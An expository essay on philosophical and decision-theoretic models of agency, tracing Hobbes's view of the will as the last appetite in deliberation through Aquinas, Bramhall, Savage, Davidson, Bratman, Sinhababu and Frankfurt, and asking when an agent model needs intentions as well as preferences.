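# Deliberation, appetite and will: how agent models separate wanting from deciding

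## Hobbes's claim that the will is the last appetite in deliberation

In philosophy and economics, an agent is anything that acts on what it wants and believes, such as a person, a dog or, on some views, a firm or a machine. A model of an agent describes how its wants and beliefs lead to its acts. The model has to account for the fact that agents want to do far more than they actually do. A guest at a party wants to go home and also wants to stay, wavers for half an hour, and leaves. The wavering is deliberation, the process of weighing the expected good and harm of an action that is still open. Philosophers have called what ends deliberation choice, decision, volition, intention or will.

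Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), the English philosopher best known for defending absolute sovereignty, gave one of the simplest accounts of deciding. He held that the will is the last want before the act, so deciding adds nothing to wanting. Philosophers have since argued over whether that is enough, or whether an agent that decides enters a further state with its own function.

### From a picture in the mind to an act

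Hobbes's best-known statement of this view is in the sixth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*. He means the title literally, since he held that every event, including mental ones, comes about when one moving body pushes another. He starts from two kinds of motion in animals. Vital motion, such as the pulse, breathing and digestion, continues throughout life and needs no thought. Voluntary motion, such as walking or speaking, begins with imagination, because nobody walks without some thought of where to go. Hobbes has argued earlier in the book that imagination is itself motion left over from the senses, so he can explain how seeing something leads to walking in terms of bodies alone.

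Hobbes places a small motion inside the body, too slight to see, between imagining a step and taking it. He calls this motion endeavour. He argues that whatever crosses a large space must first cross some small part of it, so a visible movement must start with an invisible one. Endeavour toward the thing that causes it is appetite, or desire, and endeavour away from it is aversion. An appetite is therefore already the start of the action. If nothing opposes it, the limbs move, so Hobbes does not need a further power that registers the appetite and then sets them going.

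Usually something does oppose it, because an action has several consequences, which come to mind one after another. Each good that the agent foresees raises an appetite for the action, and each harm raises an aversion to it. Hobbes defines hope as appetite with an expectation of success and fear as aversion with an expectation of hurt, so these alternate too. He calls the whole sequence deliberation, and it continues until the agent either does the thing or thinks it impossible. So nobody deliberates about the past or about what he believes is impossible, though he may deliberate about something impossible that he mistakenly thinks he can do. It also follows that how well people deliberate depends on how far and how surely they foresee the chain of consequences, which is long enough that hardly anyone sees to the end of it.

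Then comes the definition. The will is the last appetite or aversion in this run, the one "immediately adhering to the action" or to its omission. By "will" Hobbes means an act of willing and never a faculty that does the willing. (Whether the act follows the balance of all the appetites or only the one that happens to come last is a separate matter, and his wording leaves it unsettled.)

### Beasts, abandoned wishes and fear

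That definition requires neither reason nor language. A horse that shies and then moves forward again alternates between aversion and appetite just as a man does, so Hobbes concludes that beasts deliberate and therefore must also have wills. He draws this conclusion from his definition, but only experiments could settle whether a particular animal acts on outcomes it foresees.

In ordinary speech, we say that a man once had a will to do something and then changed his mind. Hobbes says that the man had only an inclination. He argues by reductio that if the earlier appetites in deliberation could make an action voluntary, the earlier aversions could equally make it involuntary, and a man who wavered before acting would have done the same thing both voluntarily and involuntarily. He concludes that only the last appetite or aversion is the will.

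Hobbes's argument shows that whether an act is voluntary must depend on a single item, the one the act actually came from. It doesn't show, as Hobbes wants, that this item is an appetite of the same sort as those before it. Someone who thinks a decision is a separate event that ends deliberation could accept every step of the argument.

For Hobbes, acts done from fear are voluntary for the same reason as acts done from greed, because the last item in deliberation can be an aversion as easily as an appetite. His usual example comes from Aristotle, and is of a man who throws his cargo into the sea to save himself from drowning. Aristotle had called such acts mixed, though nearer to the voluntary. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes calls the act entirely voluntary, since the wind makes the choice hard but the man still chooses. He keeps the word "mixed" for the prisoner who walks upright voluntarily,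 for fear of being dragged along the ground, but is going to jail against his will. Hobbes also has a political reason for his view. A few chapters later he wants promises made under threat of death to bind, because otherwise no peace treaty would, so he can't allow fear to make an act involuntary.

### The earlier version

A. E. Taylor points out in *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes* that the older text, *The Elements of Law*, circulated before the Civil War broke out. He thought it the calmer statement of doctrines that most readers know only from *Leviathan*. Its twelfth chapter describes the same alternation more plainly, with only appetite and fear taking turns. But Hobbes also makes several points there that he leaves out of the *Leviathan* chapter.

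Hobbes compares the will to a testament. A man may write down today how he wants to dispose of his goods, but the paper is not yet his will, because he can still change his mind. It becomes his will when death takes away that liberty. Hobbes treats "will" and "last will" as the same expression. He also argues that the will itself is never voluntary. Appetite and fear do not proceed from the will, because they are the will, and a man who claims that he wills to will starts an endless series. The will has the same causes as appetite and fear, chiefly the prospect of reward and punishment, so far as the person believes in it. Hobbes concludes that our actions follow our wills and our wills follow our opinions.

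The chapter closes with a sentence on intention. If deliberation breaks off partway, because the person falls asleep or has other business, the last appetite so far is an intention, or purpose. This is a very thin notion of intention, since it describes only where deliberation stood when it was interrupted. Nothing in it commits the sleeper to his purpose once he wakes, and presumably the appetites resume where they stopped.

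Promises are somewhat hard to fit into this account. Hobbes says that someone who promises a free gift is still deliberating until he gives it, and so has not yet willed it. He mentions a King Antiochus who was nicknamed Doson because he was always about to give. In a covenant, however, one party has relied on the other's promise. Hobbes counts such a promise as a sign of the will, the last act of deliberation, after which the promisor is no longer at liberty to perform or not. Yet performance may be a month away, and by Hobbes's own definition, deliberation about it should continue until the thing is done or impossible.

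Hobbes could answer that the act willed is the promising, which is over at once. That fits what he says about transferring rights by words in the present tense. But a chapter later, in the text in *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury, Volume 04*, he argues that whoever breaks a covenant contradicts himself, because he wills the doing and the not doing of the same thing at the same time. This is a contradiction only if last month's will to perform is still in force when he has an appetite to break the promise today. A will that lasts a month despite a new, opposing appetite is much more than the last appetite before an act.

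### The will as a rational appetite

Hobbes meant to replace the definition of the will as a rational appetite, which was common in the universities. Its most influential defender was the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who drew on Aristotle.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes *prohairesis*, translated as "choice", as deliberate desire for things in our own power. For him, deliberation is a search for means. A doctor takes healing as the end, without deliberating about whether to heal, and works backwards through what would bring it about until he reaches something he can do now. Choice is the resulting desire to take that step. On this account, children, animals and adults who act on the spur of the moment act voluntarily but do not choose. A man who gives in to temptation against his better judgement acts from appetite and against his choice. Aristotle therefore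 separates voluntary acts that are chosen from those that are not, while Hobbes treats all voluntary acts as one kind.

Aquinas described the difference as one between two powers of the soul. Sensitive appetite, which humans share with animals, seeks what the senses present as attractive, while the will seeks what the intellect presents as good. He called the will rational because the intellect supplies its object, though he says in the *Summa Theologiae* that the object need only seem good to the person who wills it.

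Hobbes rejects the definition of the will as a rational appetite. He defines a voluntary act as one that proceeds from the will, so if the will were a rational appetite, no voluntary act could be against reason. But people plainly do act voluntarily against reason.

Hobbes's objection works only if "rational" means "in agreement with sound reason", since a rational appetite in that sense could never produce a foolish act. Aquinas instead meant that the will follows what the intellect presents as good, and the intellect can present the wrong thing as good. He explains that passion can stop a man from applying a rule he knows well in general to the case in front of him. The man then wills something that reason would have condemned had he consulted it, so his act is both voluntary and against reason.

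Odder still, Hobbes says nearly the same when his opponent Bramhall turns the objection on him, and Aquinas could have accepted most of his reply. Bramhall cited the line a poet gives to Medea, who sees the better course and takes the worse, as proof that the will can go against the understanding. Hobbes denies this in his answer, *Of Liberty and Necessity*. He says Medea saw many reasons to spare her children, but her last judgement before killing them was that revenge on her husband outweighed those reasons. Later he went further and said that no one can will anything that does not first appear good to their understanding. He allows that passion often defeats wisdom, but says it never defeats the last dictate of the understanding, and that a fool's will follows what little understanding the fool has.

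So Hobbes and Aquinas agree that the will follows a judgement of good, which may be mistaken, but disagree over whether following it takes a special power that beasts lack. Hobbes suggests in *Leviathan* that a small change of wording turns "rational appetite" into his own definition of the will, "an appetite resulting from a precedent deliberation". That definition is also not far from Aristotle's deliberate desire. How much Hobbes differs from the Aristotelians therefore depends on what deliberation is, and they disagree widely about that.

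### Bramhall's objections

John Bramhall, the Anglican bishop of Derry, disputed the matter with Hobbes in Paris, in the presence of the Marquess of Newcastle. Bramhall afterwards sent Newcastle his opinion in writing and asked him to persuade Hobbes to reply in writing too, which Hobbes did. By 1646 Bramhall had written a response to that reply. According to Bramhall's editor in *The works of the Most Reverend Father in God*, Hobbes's part appeared in 1654 without Hobbes's knowledge, and Bramhall's *Defence of True Liberty* appeared in 1655. Hobbes then published the whole exchange, with his own comments on every section, as *The questions concerning liberty, necessity, and chance* (1656), which now makes up *The English works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury, Volume 05*. Most of it concerns whether all events are necessary, but Bramhall also thought that Hobbes was wrong about what the will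 is.

Bramhall first challenged Hobbes's example of a horse that backs away from a strange figure and then comes on again to avoid the spur. Hobbes had asked what else a deliberating man does, and Bramhall answered that he does much more. The horse, he argued, is afraid, and fear is usually of one thing, while deliberation compares several means to the same end. A horse that deliberated would compare the dangers of going on and of stopping, choose the lesser, and consider whether it owed something to the master who feeds it. Bramhall's general definition is close to Aristotle's: deliberation is an inquiry by reason into which means are fit for some end that the person wishes for.

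Hobbes replied that Bramhall's definition is circular, since the reason a man uses in deliberating is the deliberation itself. This objection counts against Bramhall's phrasing but little else. Hobbes's more serious reply is that language lets men calculate and form general propositions and syllogisms, which beasts cannot do, but that men deliberate as beasts do. They imagine one thing and then another, and consider whether each, taken singly, serves their ends. Hobbes does not explain how an agent who only ever considers things one at a time finds one better than another.

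Bramhall's best objection to Hobbes's account of the will is an analogy with a compass needle, which swings to and fro before it settles on the pole. He said Hobbes might as well claim that the swinging and the coming to rest are the same thing. He also made a verbal point, that the final appetite cannot be the *last* will if the earlier ones were not wills. Finally, he argued that if only the last appetite is the will, no one can ever say "this is my will", because he does not yet know whether another appetite will follow.

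Hobbes never answered the needle example, but he conceded much of the verbal point. He wrote that the earlier appetites are separate wills, each destroying the one before, and that both the man who has them and God who sees them count them as wills. People usually call them intentions or inclinations, and keep the word "will" for the one that the voluntary action follows. Elsewhere in the same comments, he explains that will and appetite are "the very same thing", and that a man knows he has a will, for the time, to whatever he has an appetite for. In public, where people have to judge one another's actions, only the last appetite passes for the will.

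This answers the worry about "this is my will", because a man can say it truly of his will for the moment. But Hobbes loses the sharp line that he drew in *Leviathan* between a will and a mere inclination. The line now marks which appetite an outsider should hold the man to, and no longer any difference inside him. Bramhall's claim about the needle concerned that inner difference. A needle at rest is in a different condition from one passing through north on its way elsewhere, and one can tell them apart by knocking the compass lightly.

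Hobbes uses the same device, the judge's point of view, to deal with sudden acts. If will is an appetite resulting from deliberation, then a man who lashes out in anger, with a single appetite and no time to think, seems to have no will. Hobbes wants to count the blow as voluntary because it is reasonable to punish it. He says that a single appetite is also the last one, and that no act of a man counts as undeliberated, because he has had his whole life to consider whether to do that kind of thing. Bramhall called this a contradiction. Hobbes answered that the man did not deliberate, but that the judge will treat him as if he had because he ought to have. The two statements are consistent, but the second is a rule for courts and doesn't explain how the blow came about. Hobbes explains the blow by the single appetite alone, so he has to remove "resulting from a precedent deliberation" from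 his definition of will.

Bramhall's remaining complaint was that Hobbes failed to distinguish the rational will from the sensitive appetite, and the faculty of willing from the act. Hobbes has the stronger argument here. A sleeping man has the power of sight but sees nothing, and likewise the power of willing is not itself a will. He also says that men, not wills, are rational or sensual. When Bramhall writes that the understanding proposes and the will elects, he describes a man's choice as though two smaller persons inside him made it, which doesn't explain the choice.

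An exchange with Bramhall raises a problem for Hobbes's account that he seems not to have noticed. Bramhall objected that if a passing appetite is no will, then consenting to a wicked desire is no sin. Hobbes replied that it is no sin to have an appetite for another man's bread, even with consent to eat it. The sin, he said, lies in the design to take it from him, even if the design fails. That seems right. But a design that can fail, and that is distinct from the appetite for the bread, looks like a decision the man has already made about something he has yet to do. Hobbes's official list, from endeavour to last appetite, has no separate place for such a decision.

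### Desire, preference, goal and intention

Later writers use four words for what Hobbes covers with "appetite" and "will", and an example about a toothache shows how they differ. On Monday a woman has a bad tooth. She wants the pain to stop and she dreads the drill. Both are desires, and the dread is what Hobbes calls an aversion. They are also standing desires, because they persist while she is busy with other things and both remain even though they conflict.

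Suppose a patient tells a friend that she would rather have a filling this week than next month, and next month rather than never. She is stating a preference, which is a ranking of options. The friend can infer from it what she would pick, but not whether she would pick it after long wavering, from habit or on a whim.

She also wishes that the tooth had never gone bad, and she would like to have it filled without missing work, though the dentist is open only during office hours. Neither wish is a goal in the logics of agency, which are formal systems that philosophers and computer scientists use to describe what an agent believes, wants and does. In these logics, a goal is a desire that the agent has chosen, that is consistent with her other goals, and that she believes she can achieve. Having the tooth filled this week becomes a goal once she settles on it.

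On Monday afternoon she books a dental appointment for Thursday at nine. She now has an intention, which is a course of action, in this case a future one, that she has decided on and is committed to. Being committed means she will drop the intention only under certain conditions, such as the dentist falling ill. She therefore declines when a colleague proposes breakfast on Thursday.

Hobbes would describe the week differently. The wish for relief dominates on Monday and the fear of the drill on Wednesday night, but neither is yet the will that makes an act voluntary. The will comes on Thursday, when she sits down in the chair or walks out of the waiting room. He can add that making the booking and refusing the breakfast were also acts, each with its own last appetite. But he has to believe that a new appetite arose each time and happened to fit the one before. The case for treating intention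 as a separate state starts from doubts about that.

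## Deciding whether a preference ordering is enough

The simplest model of an agent consists of a ranking of outcomes and an estimate of how likely each outcome is under each available act, without appetites or intentions. Economists have built most of their theories of choice on it. If this model is enough, a woman who books a dental appointment on Monday for Thursday needs no further state of mind to get her there than a preference, on Thursday, for going over staying away.

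### What the ordering contains

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the model its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage calls these options acts, and he calls the ways the world might be (egg good, egg rotten) states. Each act has a consequence in each state.

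For example, suppose a six-egg omelette has a utility of 6 for the cook, a five-egg omelette 5 and a ruined one 0, and that washing a saucer lowers his utility by 0.5. If the chance of a rotten egg is one in twenty, breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. Breaking it into a saucer first has an expected utility of 0.95 × 5.5 + 0.05 × 4.5 = 5.45, and throwing it away has a utility of 5. The cook therefore prefers to break the egg into the bowl.

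Savage's own theorem runs in the opposite direction, deriving numbers for an agent's beliefs and values from its preferences. He showed that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and one utility function u (apart from the choice of zero and unit), such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when Σ P(s)u(f(s)) > Σ P(s)u(g(s)), at least for acts with finitely many possible consequences. One axiom requires a complete ordering, so that of any two acts the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires the agent, when ranking two acts, to ignore any states in which they have the same consequence.

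Preferences can, in turn, be inferred from choices. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. He required only that her choices be consistent, so she must not buy the second basket at other prices while she can still afford the first. Because the model requires no knowledge of what happens inside the chooser, it applies to firms and pigeons as well as people.

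Two cooks who would choose alike in every situation have the same preferences, probabilities and utilities, even if one worries for five minutes first and the other acts from habit.

The model also has nothing between deciding and acting. Decision theorists can bring in time by letting the agent rank whole strategies, each specifying what to do in every circumstance that may arise. If her utilities stay fixed and she updates her probabilities correctly, then at each later step she will still prefer to continue with the strategy she ranked highest at the start. She doesn't need to remember choosing it, because she can work out the answer again. But this assumes that recalculating takes no time or effort and that no other strategy ties with her best one.

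Hobbes at least describes a process that leads up to the choice, but his account has the same gap after the choice, because by his definition an agent who is going to act deliberates until it acts.

His definition also makes it hard to identify the will except by looking at what the agent did. The philosopher Donald Davidson raised this difficulty in *Freedom to Act* (1973) about a law of action proposed by Paul Churchland. Under that law, an agent does whatever he believes is the best way to get what he wants, provided he knows how, is able to, and has no overriding want. Davidson objected that it is unclear how we could show that a want is overriding, except by the fact that it overrides. He added that someone may have the want and the belief and never put them together.

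In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip slackens. His appetite came last before the movement and caused it, yet he didn't let go intentionally. This is awkward for Hobbes, but it doesn't by itself support treating intention as a separate state, because an intention to let go could unnerve the climber in the same way. Davidson despaired of spelling out how an attitude must cause a movement for the movement to be intentional.

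### Davidson's all-out judgement

Davidson once denied that intention was a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he held in 1963 that giving the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the act in terms of a desire and a belief. A man nails boards together with the intention of building a squirrel house if he wants to build one and nails the boards because he believes this will help. But someone can intend to build a squirrel house without having started. In *Intending* (1978), Davidson calls this pure intending, and points out that such a person may never have deliberated about it and may never act on it, in which case there is no act to redescribe.

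Davidson tried to explain pure intending without bringing in mysterious acts of will. He started from the idea that we naturally express a desire as a value judgement. A cook who wants to improve a stew can say that it is desirable to improve its taste. If he believes that sage will improve it, he has grounds for thinking it desirable to add sage. But adding sage is desirable only in that respect, and the cook may also think it would waste the last sage in the house. He can hold any number of such judgements, for and against, without intending to do anything. Davidson therefore identified the intention with "an all-out, unconditional judgement that the action is desirable", and added that the agent's beliefs must be consistent with his performing it.

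Davidson's all-out judgement is close to the last dictate of the understanding, which Hobbes said no passion ever defeats. The main difference is that a person can already hold an all-out judgement on Monday about what to do on Thursday. The judgement is also a state in its own right. For this reason Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, reads the account as anti-reductionist and takes intention to be an irreducible state of the person.

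It is still a judgement of value, though, and people seem able to judge one way and decide another. A smoker concludes that she ought to quit but decides to keep smoking. Davidson answered that her conclusion is conditional on the considerations she has in view, while her unconditional judgement favours smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few have found this convincing. It seems possible to believe that the balance of reasons favours quitting, recognise that quitting is therefore better, and still not intend to quit.

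### Equal options

Suppose the chance of a rotten egg is one in ten. The bowl is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to the cook, and the saucer is worth 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 4.5, which is also 5.4. He is indifferent between them, but he still has to choose one. The traditional example of this problem is Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that Davidson's account of intention as an all-out judgement can't explain how people settle on one of two equal options. If the judgement ranks an option above every alternative, nobody can decide between equal options, though people do so all the time. If it ranks an option only as no worse than the alternatives, an agent can make the judgement about both options at once, and so intend both, even when he knows he can't do both.

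Eugene Chislenko has defended the first reading. He suggests that the ass can let itself drift until it happens to be nearer one bale, which it then has reason to prefer. That may work for hay, but it doesn't work when two options are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are too different to count as exactly equal. Someone torn between jobs in Lisbon and Oslo will probably still be torn if the Lisbon salary rises by a hundred euros. If the jobs had been exactly equal, the extra money would have settled the choice. Savage's axiom of a complete ordering assumes that no options are on a par.

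A modeller can add a rule that breaks ties at random. This is enough for the choice about the egg, because the cook acts on it at once. But an agent that tosses a coin every morning to choose between Lisbon and Oslo will repeatedly abandon its preparations for one city and start preparing for the other. The rule works here only if the agent remembers the result of the first toss and treats the choice as settled, and a memory with that effect is much like an intention.

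### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman thinks the purpose of intentions is to settle questions in advance. He set out this theory in a series of papers and then in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People can't think everything through at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate what they do today with what they and others will do tomorrow. So they settle parts of the future early by forming intentions, which are the elements of plans that they fill in later.

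An intention affects later thinking in three ways. First, someone who has decided to do something must still work out how. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a survey of formal models based on Bratman's theory, gives the example of a person who decides in autumn to visit Paris in the spring. Over the following months he chooses a weekend, then the train over the plane, then the seven o'clock train over the nine o'clock. Second, an intention rules out incompatible options. Once a lecturer has decided to drive to Amsterdam, she has no reason to study the railway timetable. Third, an intention makes reconsideration less likely, so she doesn't ask herself every hour whether to give the lecture.

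Bratman argues that even a predominant desire needn't settle what a person will do. His example is a desire to go to the Tanner library at noon, which Sinhababu (2013) quotes in order to answer it in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. This may be Bratman's strongest desire about what to do at noon, but he might still be seriously considering taking the afternoon off to go to a concert, and he might still be deliberating when noon comes. If he intended to go to the library, he would regard the matter as settled. This view directly contradicts Hobbes, who holds that the strongest desire becomes a will simply by being the strongest at the moment of action.

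Intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires don't. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and wanting to finish his paper today, while knowing that he can't do both. Having both desires is not irrational, but intending to do both would be. He calls intentions strongly consistent when the agent could carry out all of them together in a world where his beliefs are true, and he holds that rational intentions are, other things being equal, strongly consistent. This is because a plan that the agent can't carry out as a whole doesn't help him coordinate anything.

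A preference ordering can't represent this difference because it ranks the options after the conflicts between desires have been resolved. It places "paper and no basketball" above or below "basketball and no paper", and it doesn't include "both" as an option.

Some philosophers doubt that the norm exists. If deciding to do something gave the agent an extra reason to do it, a foolish decision could justify itself, which can't be right. But if it gives no extra reason, Bratman seems to recommend a habit of thought because it usually works well, even on occasions when following it is irrational. He has since argued that the norm only forbids a combination of attitudes, so the agent can comply either by acting on the intention or by giving it up. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, among others, think there is no special norm, only the ordinary reasons for acting one way or another. This dispute is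 about what agents ought to do, so a modeller can leave it open and still accept that people who decide in advance mostly avoid making plans that clash.

### The two video games

The Simple View is Bratman's name for the claim that doing something intentionally always requires intending to do it. If intentions must be consistent, this claim is false, and Bratman builds his counterexample to it in stages.

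A skilled player steers a missile at a target in a video game. The game is hard, and he doubts that he will hit the target. He does hit it, in the way he was trying to and because of his skill, so he hits it intentionally. On the Simple View, he also intended to hit it. That is acceptable, since a person can intend to do something while doubting that he will succeed.

The player is ambidextrous, so he next plays two machines at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1, as intentionally as before, and misses target 2. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and doubts, so if he intended to hit either, he intended to hit both.

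Now someone links the machines and tells him. If both missiles are about to strike, both games shut down, so he can hit either target but not both. There is a reward for hitting either one. It still makes sense to play both games. Suppose each hand succeeds three times in ten, independently of the other. Playing one game gives him a 30% chance of the reward, and playing both gives him 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. (If each hand succeeded more than half the time, he would do better with one game, so the example depends on his doubting that he can hit either target.) He plays both and hits target 1, again intentionally. On the Simple View, he must have intended to hit target 1 and, by symmetry, target 2 as well. But he knows he can't hit both, so these intentions would be inconsistent with his beliefs and he would be irrational. Since he is behaving sensibly, Bratman concludes that he intended to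 hit neither target, though he intentionally hit one.

A defender of the Simple View might say that the player intentionally hit only "one or other of the two targets". Bratman replies that this would be true of someone who fired a single gun towards two targets close together. But the player follows each target with a different hand, corrects his aim for that target, and stops when he sees that he has hit it. The reward doesn't give him a reason to have both intentions despite the clash, because he only needs to try for each target, and he can consistently intend to try for both.

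The player aims at two outcomes that he knows exclude each other, and each aim guides one of his hands. In his later book, Bratman calls this endeavouring and explains it as a guiding desire. Unlike intentions, aims of this kind are allowed to conflict, so the player can't plan the rest of his day around hitting target 1 as he could if he intended to hit it.

Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that all look like intentions. One could instead keep the Simple View and say that the demand for consistency is sometimes overridden, as when trying for both is the best way to get one. Others propose partial intentions, modelled on partial belief. The example doesn't show which view is right, since all of them predict the same behaviour from the player. The case for Bratman's reading rests on the role of intentions in planning, which gives a reason to reserve the word "intention" for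 states that further plans can build on. Preferences alone explain the player's behaviour quite well, since he ranks a 42% chance above a 30% chance.

### Intention as desire and belief

Several philosophers think Bratman described something real but misjudged what it consists of. Robert Audi proposed in 1973 that to intend an action is to believe that one will do it and to have a suitable desire that guides one towards it. This is too loose as it stands, because the belief and the desire might be unrelated. To explain why intentions are stable, Michael Ridge added a desire not to deliberate further unless relevant new information turns up.

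Sinhababu defends reduction but rejects Ridge's addition of a desire not to deliberate further. Desires direct attention towards whatever bears on satisfying them, so someone with this desire would watch their own mind for signs of deliberation. People who have made up their minds don't usually do that. They may even have spare time and not care whether they deliberate further.

On Sinhababu's account, a person intends an outcome if she desires it, believes that a certain situation will arise in which some behaviour of hers would make it more likely, and is disposed to act on that desire and belief, without further reasoning, once she believes the situation has arisen. The force of a desire is its strength multiplied by the rise in probability that the behaviour brings. If the woman's desire for a sound tooth has strength 10, and going to the dentist raises her chance of one from 0.1 to 0.9,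 the force in favour of going is 8. If her dread of the drill has strength 7, and going raises the chance of drilling from 0 to 1, the force against is 7. On Monday, then, she already has a desire that will move her to go at nine on Thursday. That desire is her intention, and it is also what Hobbes would call the winning appetite, identified in advance by what it would do.

This also answers Davidson's point about people who never put want and belief together, because such people would need further reasoning before they acted. It offers a reply on each of the roles Bratman assigns to intentions. Intentions pose problems about means because desires do, as when a desire to be at the library draws attention to buses. Resistance to reconsidering intentions needs no special explanation, because people don't usually reconsider their beliefs either until something prompts them. Agents rule out incompatible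 options because of what they believe about their own futures. In Sinhababu's example, Mike has no desire at eight to go to the library but believes that by noon he will intend to go, and will go. He won't make other plans for noon, just as he wouldn't plan to issue a papal bull then if he believed he wouldn't be Pope.

Sinhababu claims that his desire-based theory explains failed intentions better than Bratman's does. In one example, Susie has decided to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, she changes her mind, though she has learned nothing new. On Sinhababu's account, vivid images of something desired strengthen the desire, so her desire for Robert overtakes her desire to stop him stealing her money. A hungry man's intention to eat three pies fades after the first, while a politician's intention to reform health care can last for years, because the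 desires behind them behave differently. Bratman's theory offers no obvious reason why some intentions should be much firmer than others.

In the video games case, the account's definition implies that the player intends to hit each target, because he wants to hit it, thinks aiming at it makes that more likely, and acts on that desire and belief. He doesn't believe he will hit either one, so he has no contradictory beliefs about what he will do, and he isn't irrational.

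Near-ties are harder for Sinhababu's account to explain. He describes Tanya, who wavers between vodka and tequila on her way to the bar because small fluctuations make first one desire stronger, then the other. That is plausible for drinks, but people also toss a coin between two equally good routes in the morning and take the chosen one in the evening without wavering. Sinhababu could say that the toss gives them a belief about which route they will take, and that this belief rules out the other route. Yet on his account people infer that belief from the state of their desires, and if those desires are still equally strong, they have nothing to infer it from. He would have to find a further desire, perhaps to abide by the coin. Whether people have such a desire whenever they stick to an arbitrary choice is a question for psychology.

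Sinhababu claims only that human intentions are made of beliefs and desires. He grants that one could follow Bratman and build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not.

### Intention as a kind of belief

A different reduction identifies intentions with beliefs about what one will do. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, attributes this view to David Velleman and Kieran Setiya. The view starts from the oddity of remarks like "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go". If intending to go includes believing that one will, the speaker is close to contradicting himself. Velleman and Setiya add further conditions, since a person can believe that he is about to trip without intending to. For Velleman, the belief must also help make itself true. Identifying intentions with beliefs explains why intentions must be consistent, since beliefs must be consistent. It also conflicts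 with Hobbes's claim that the will is an appetite.

Some cases seem to show that people can intend to do something without believing they will do it. Bratman intends to stop at the bookshop on his way home, but he knows he tends to cycle on autopilot, so he doesn't believe he will stop. Davidson's typist tries to make ten carbon copies at once and doubts that the last ones are legible, but if all ten come out, he has made them intentionally. Defenders of the belief requirement reply that these people intend only to try, or that forming an intention raises one's confidence without always producing full belief.

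Sinhababu offers a counterexample to the weaker claim about confidence. A wizard convinces Bridget, a fidgety girl, that if she ever intends to bounce in her chair, she will freeze and only imagine that she is bouncing. Then a demon arrives who eats everyone who doesn't bounce. Bridget bounces on purpose, though she is almost certain that she is sitting still. The case is far-fetched, but a counterexample only has to be possible.

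The view also has trouble explaining what evidence supports the belief. People normally need evidence for a belief about the future, but a decision seems to create one without any beforehand. Paul Grice, who thought that intending does involve believing, called this "a case of licensed wishful thinking". He held that we infer what we will do from the state of our will, so that state can't itself be the belief. Clark takes a middle position, holding that intending to do something always brings a belief that one will do it, but that the belief is not part of the intention.

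### Frankfurt's effective desire

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) uses "will" in a sense close to Hobbes's. A person's will is the desire that moves, or would move, the person all the way to action, whether or not any deliberation came first. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last want a second-order volition. If the addict takes the drug anyway, the desire for the drug was his will, even though he wanted his will to be the desire to refrain.

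Frankfurt distinguishes the will in this sense from intention. He says someone may have a settled intention to do one thing but do another because a conflicting desire proves stronger. The addict, for example, can intend all week to refrain and still relapse on Saturday. A model that contains only the effective desire will represent the relapse correctly but leave out his earlier intention. Frankfurt's definition of the will is suited to identifying which desire produced the act, but the notion of intention is needed to describe what the agent had decided beforehand.

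### When a model needs intentions

To test whether a preference ordering is enough, a modeller can imagine that the agent forgets its decision before acting on it. If the agent would work out the choice again and do the same thing, preferences and probabilities are enough. They are enough for most economic uses, such as predicting how shoppers respond to a price or checking whether a set of choices is consistent. They are also enough for the cook with his egg and the player at his two machines. The same is true of an ideal agent who plans far ahead, as long as her preferences are stable, one plan is better than all the others, and thinking takes her no time or effort.

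A model needs a state that functions as an intention when forgetting a decision would change what happens. This applies to agents that have too little time to deliberate again at each step, and to agents that have settled on one of several equally preferred options. It also applies to projects in which today's step makes sense only if the agent, or someone else, can count on tomorrow's.

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, illustrate this with a household robot named Bobby. The first version sets out to buy beer, turns back when someone tells it to clean, and abandons the cleaning when someone else wants a car cleared of snow. Its successor puts off every task until the last moment, and reaches the grocer's minutes after closing because a bridge was open. A third version schedules its tasks but can't reschedule them. It starts a three-hour clean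 at noon, misses its two o'clock shopping, and there is no dinner. All three could rank beer, clean floors and dinner in exactly the same order. To describe what is wrong with them, or to repair it, one has to represent which tasks each robot has taken on, for what time, and what makes it let go of them.

That state may still consist of a desire and a belief, as Sinhababu thinks it does in people. A modeller who agrees must make the desire stable enough, and give the belief about future action enough influence over new plans, for the robot to bring the groceries home.

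## Modelling the weighing of good and harm, and when it stops

A preference ordering doesn't describe how an agent reaches a decision. Hobbes does, but in two ways that can conflict. In *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, he calls deliberation the "whole sum of desires, aversions, hopes and fears", yet he identifies the will with only the last of them. Their order doesn't affect the sum, but it determines which comes last. For example, a man at the end of a pier might think four times of how pleasant a swim would be and then once of how cold the water is. He would probably jump if he went by the sum, but not if he went by his final aversion to the cold.

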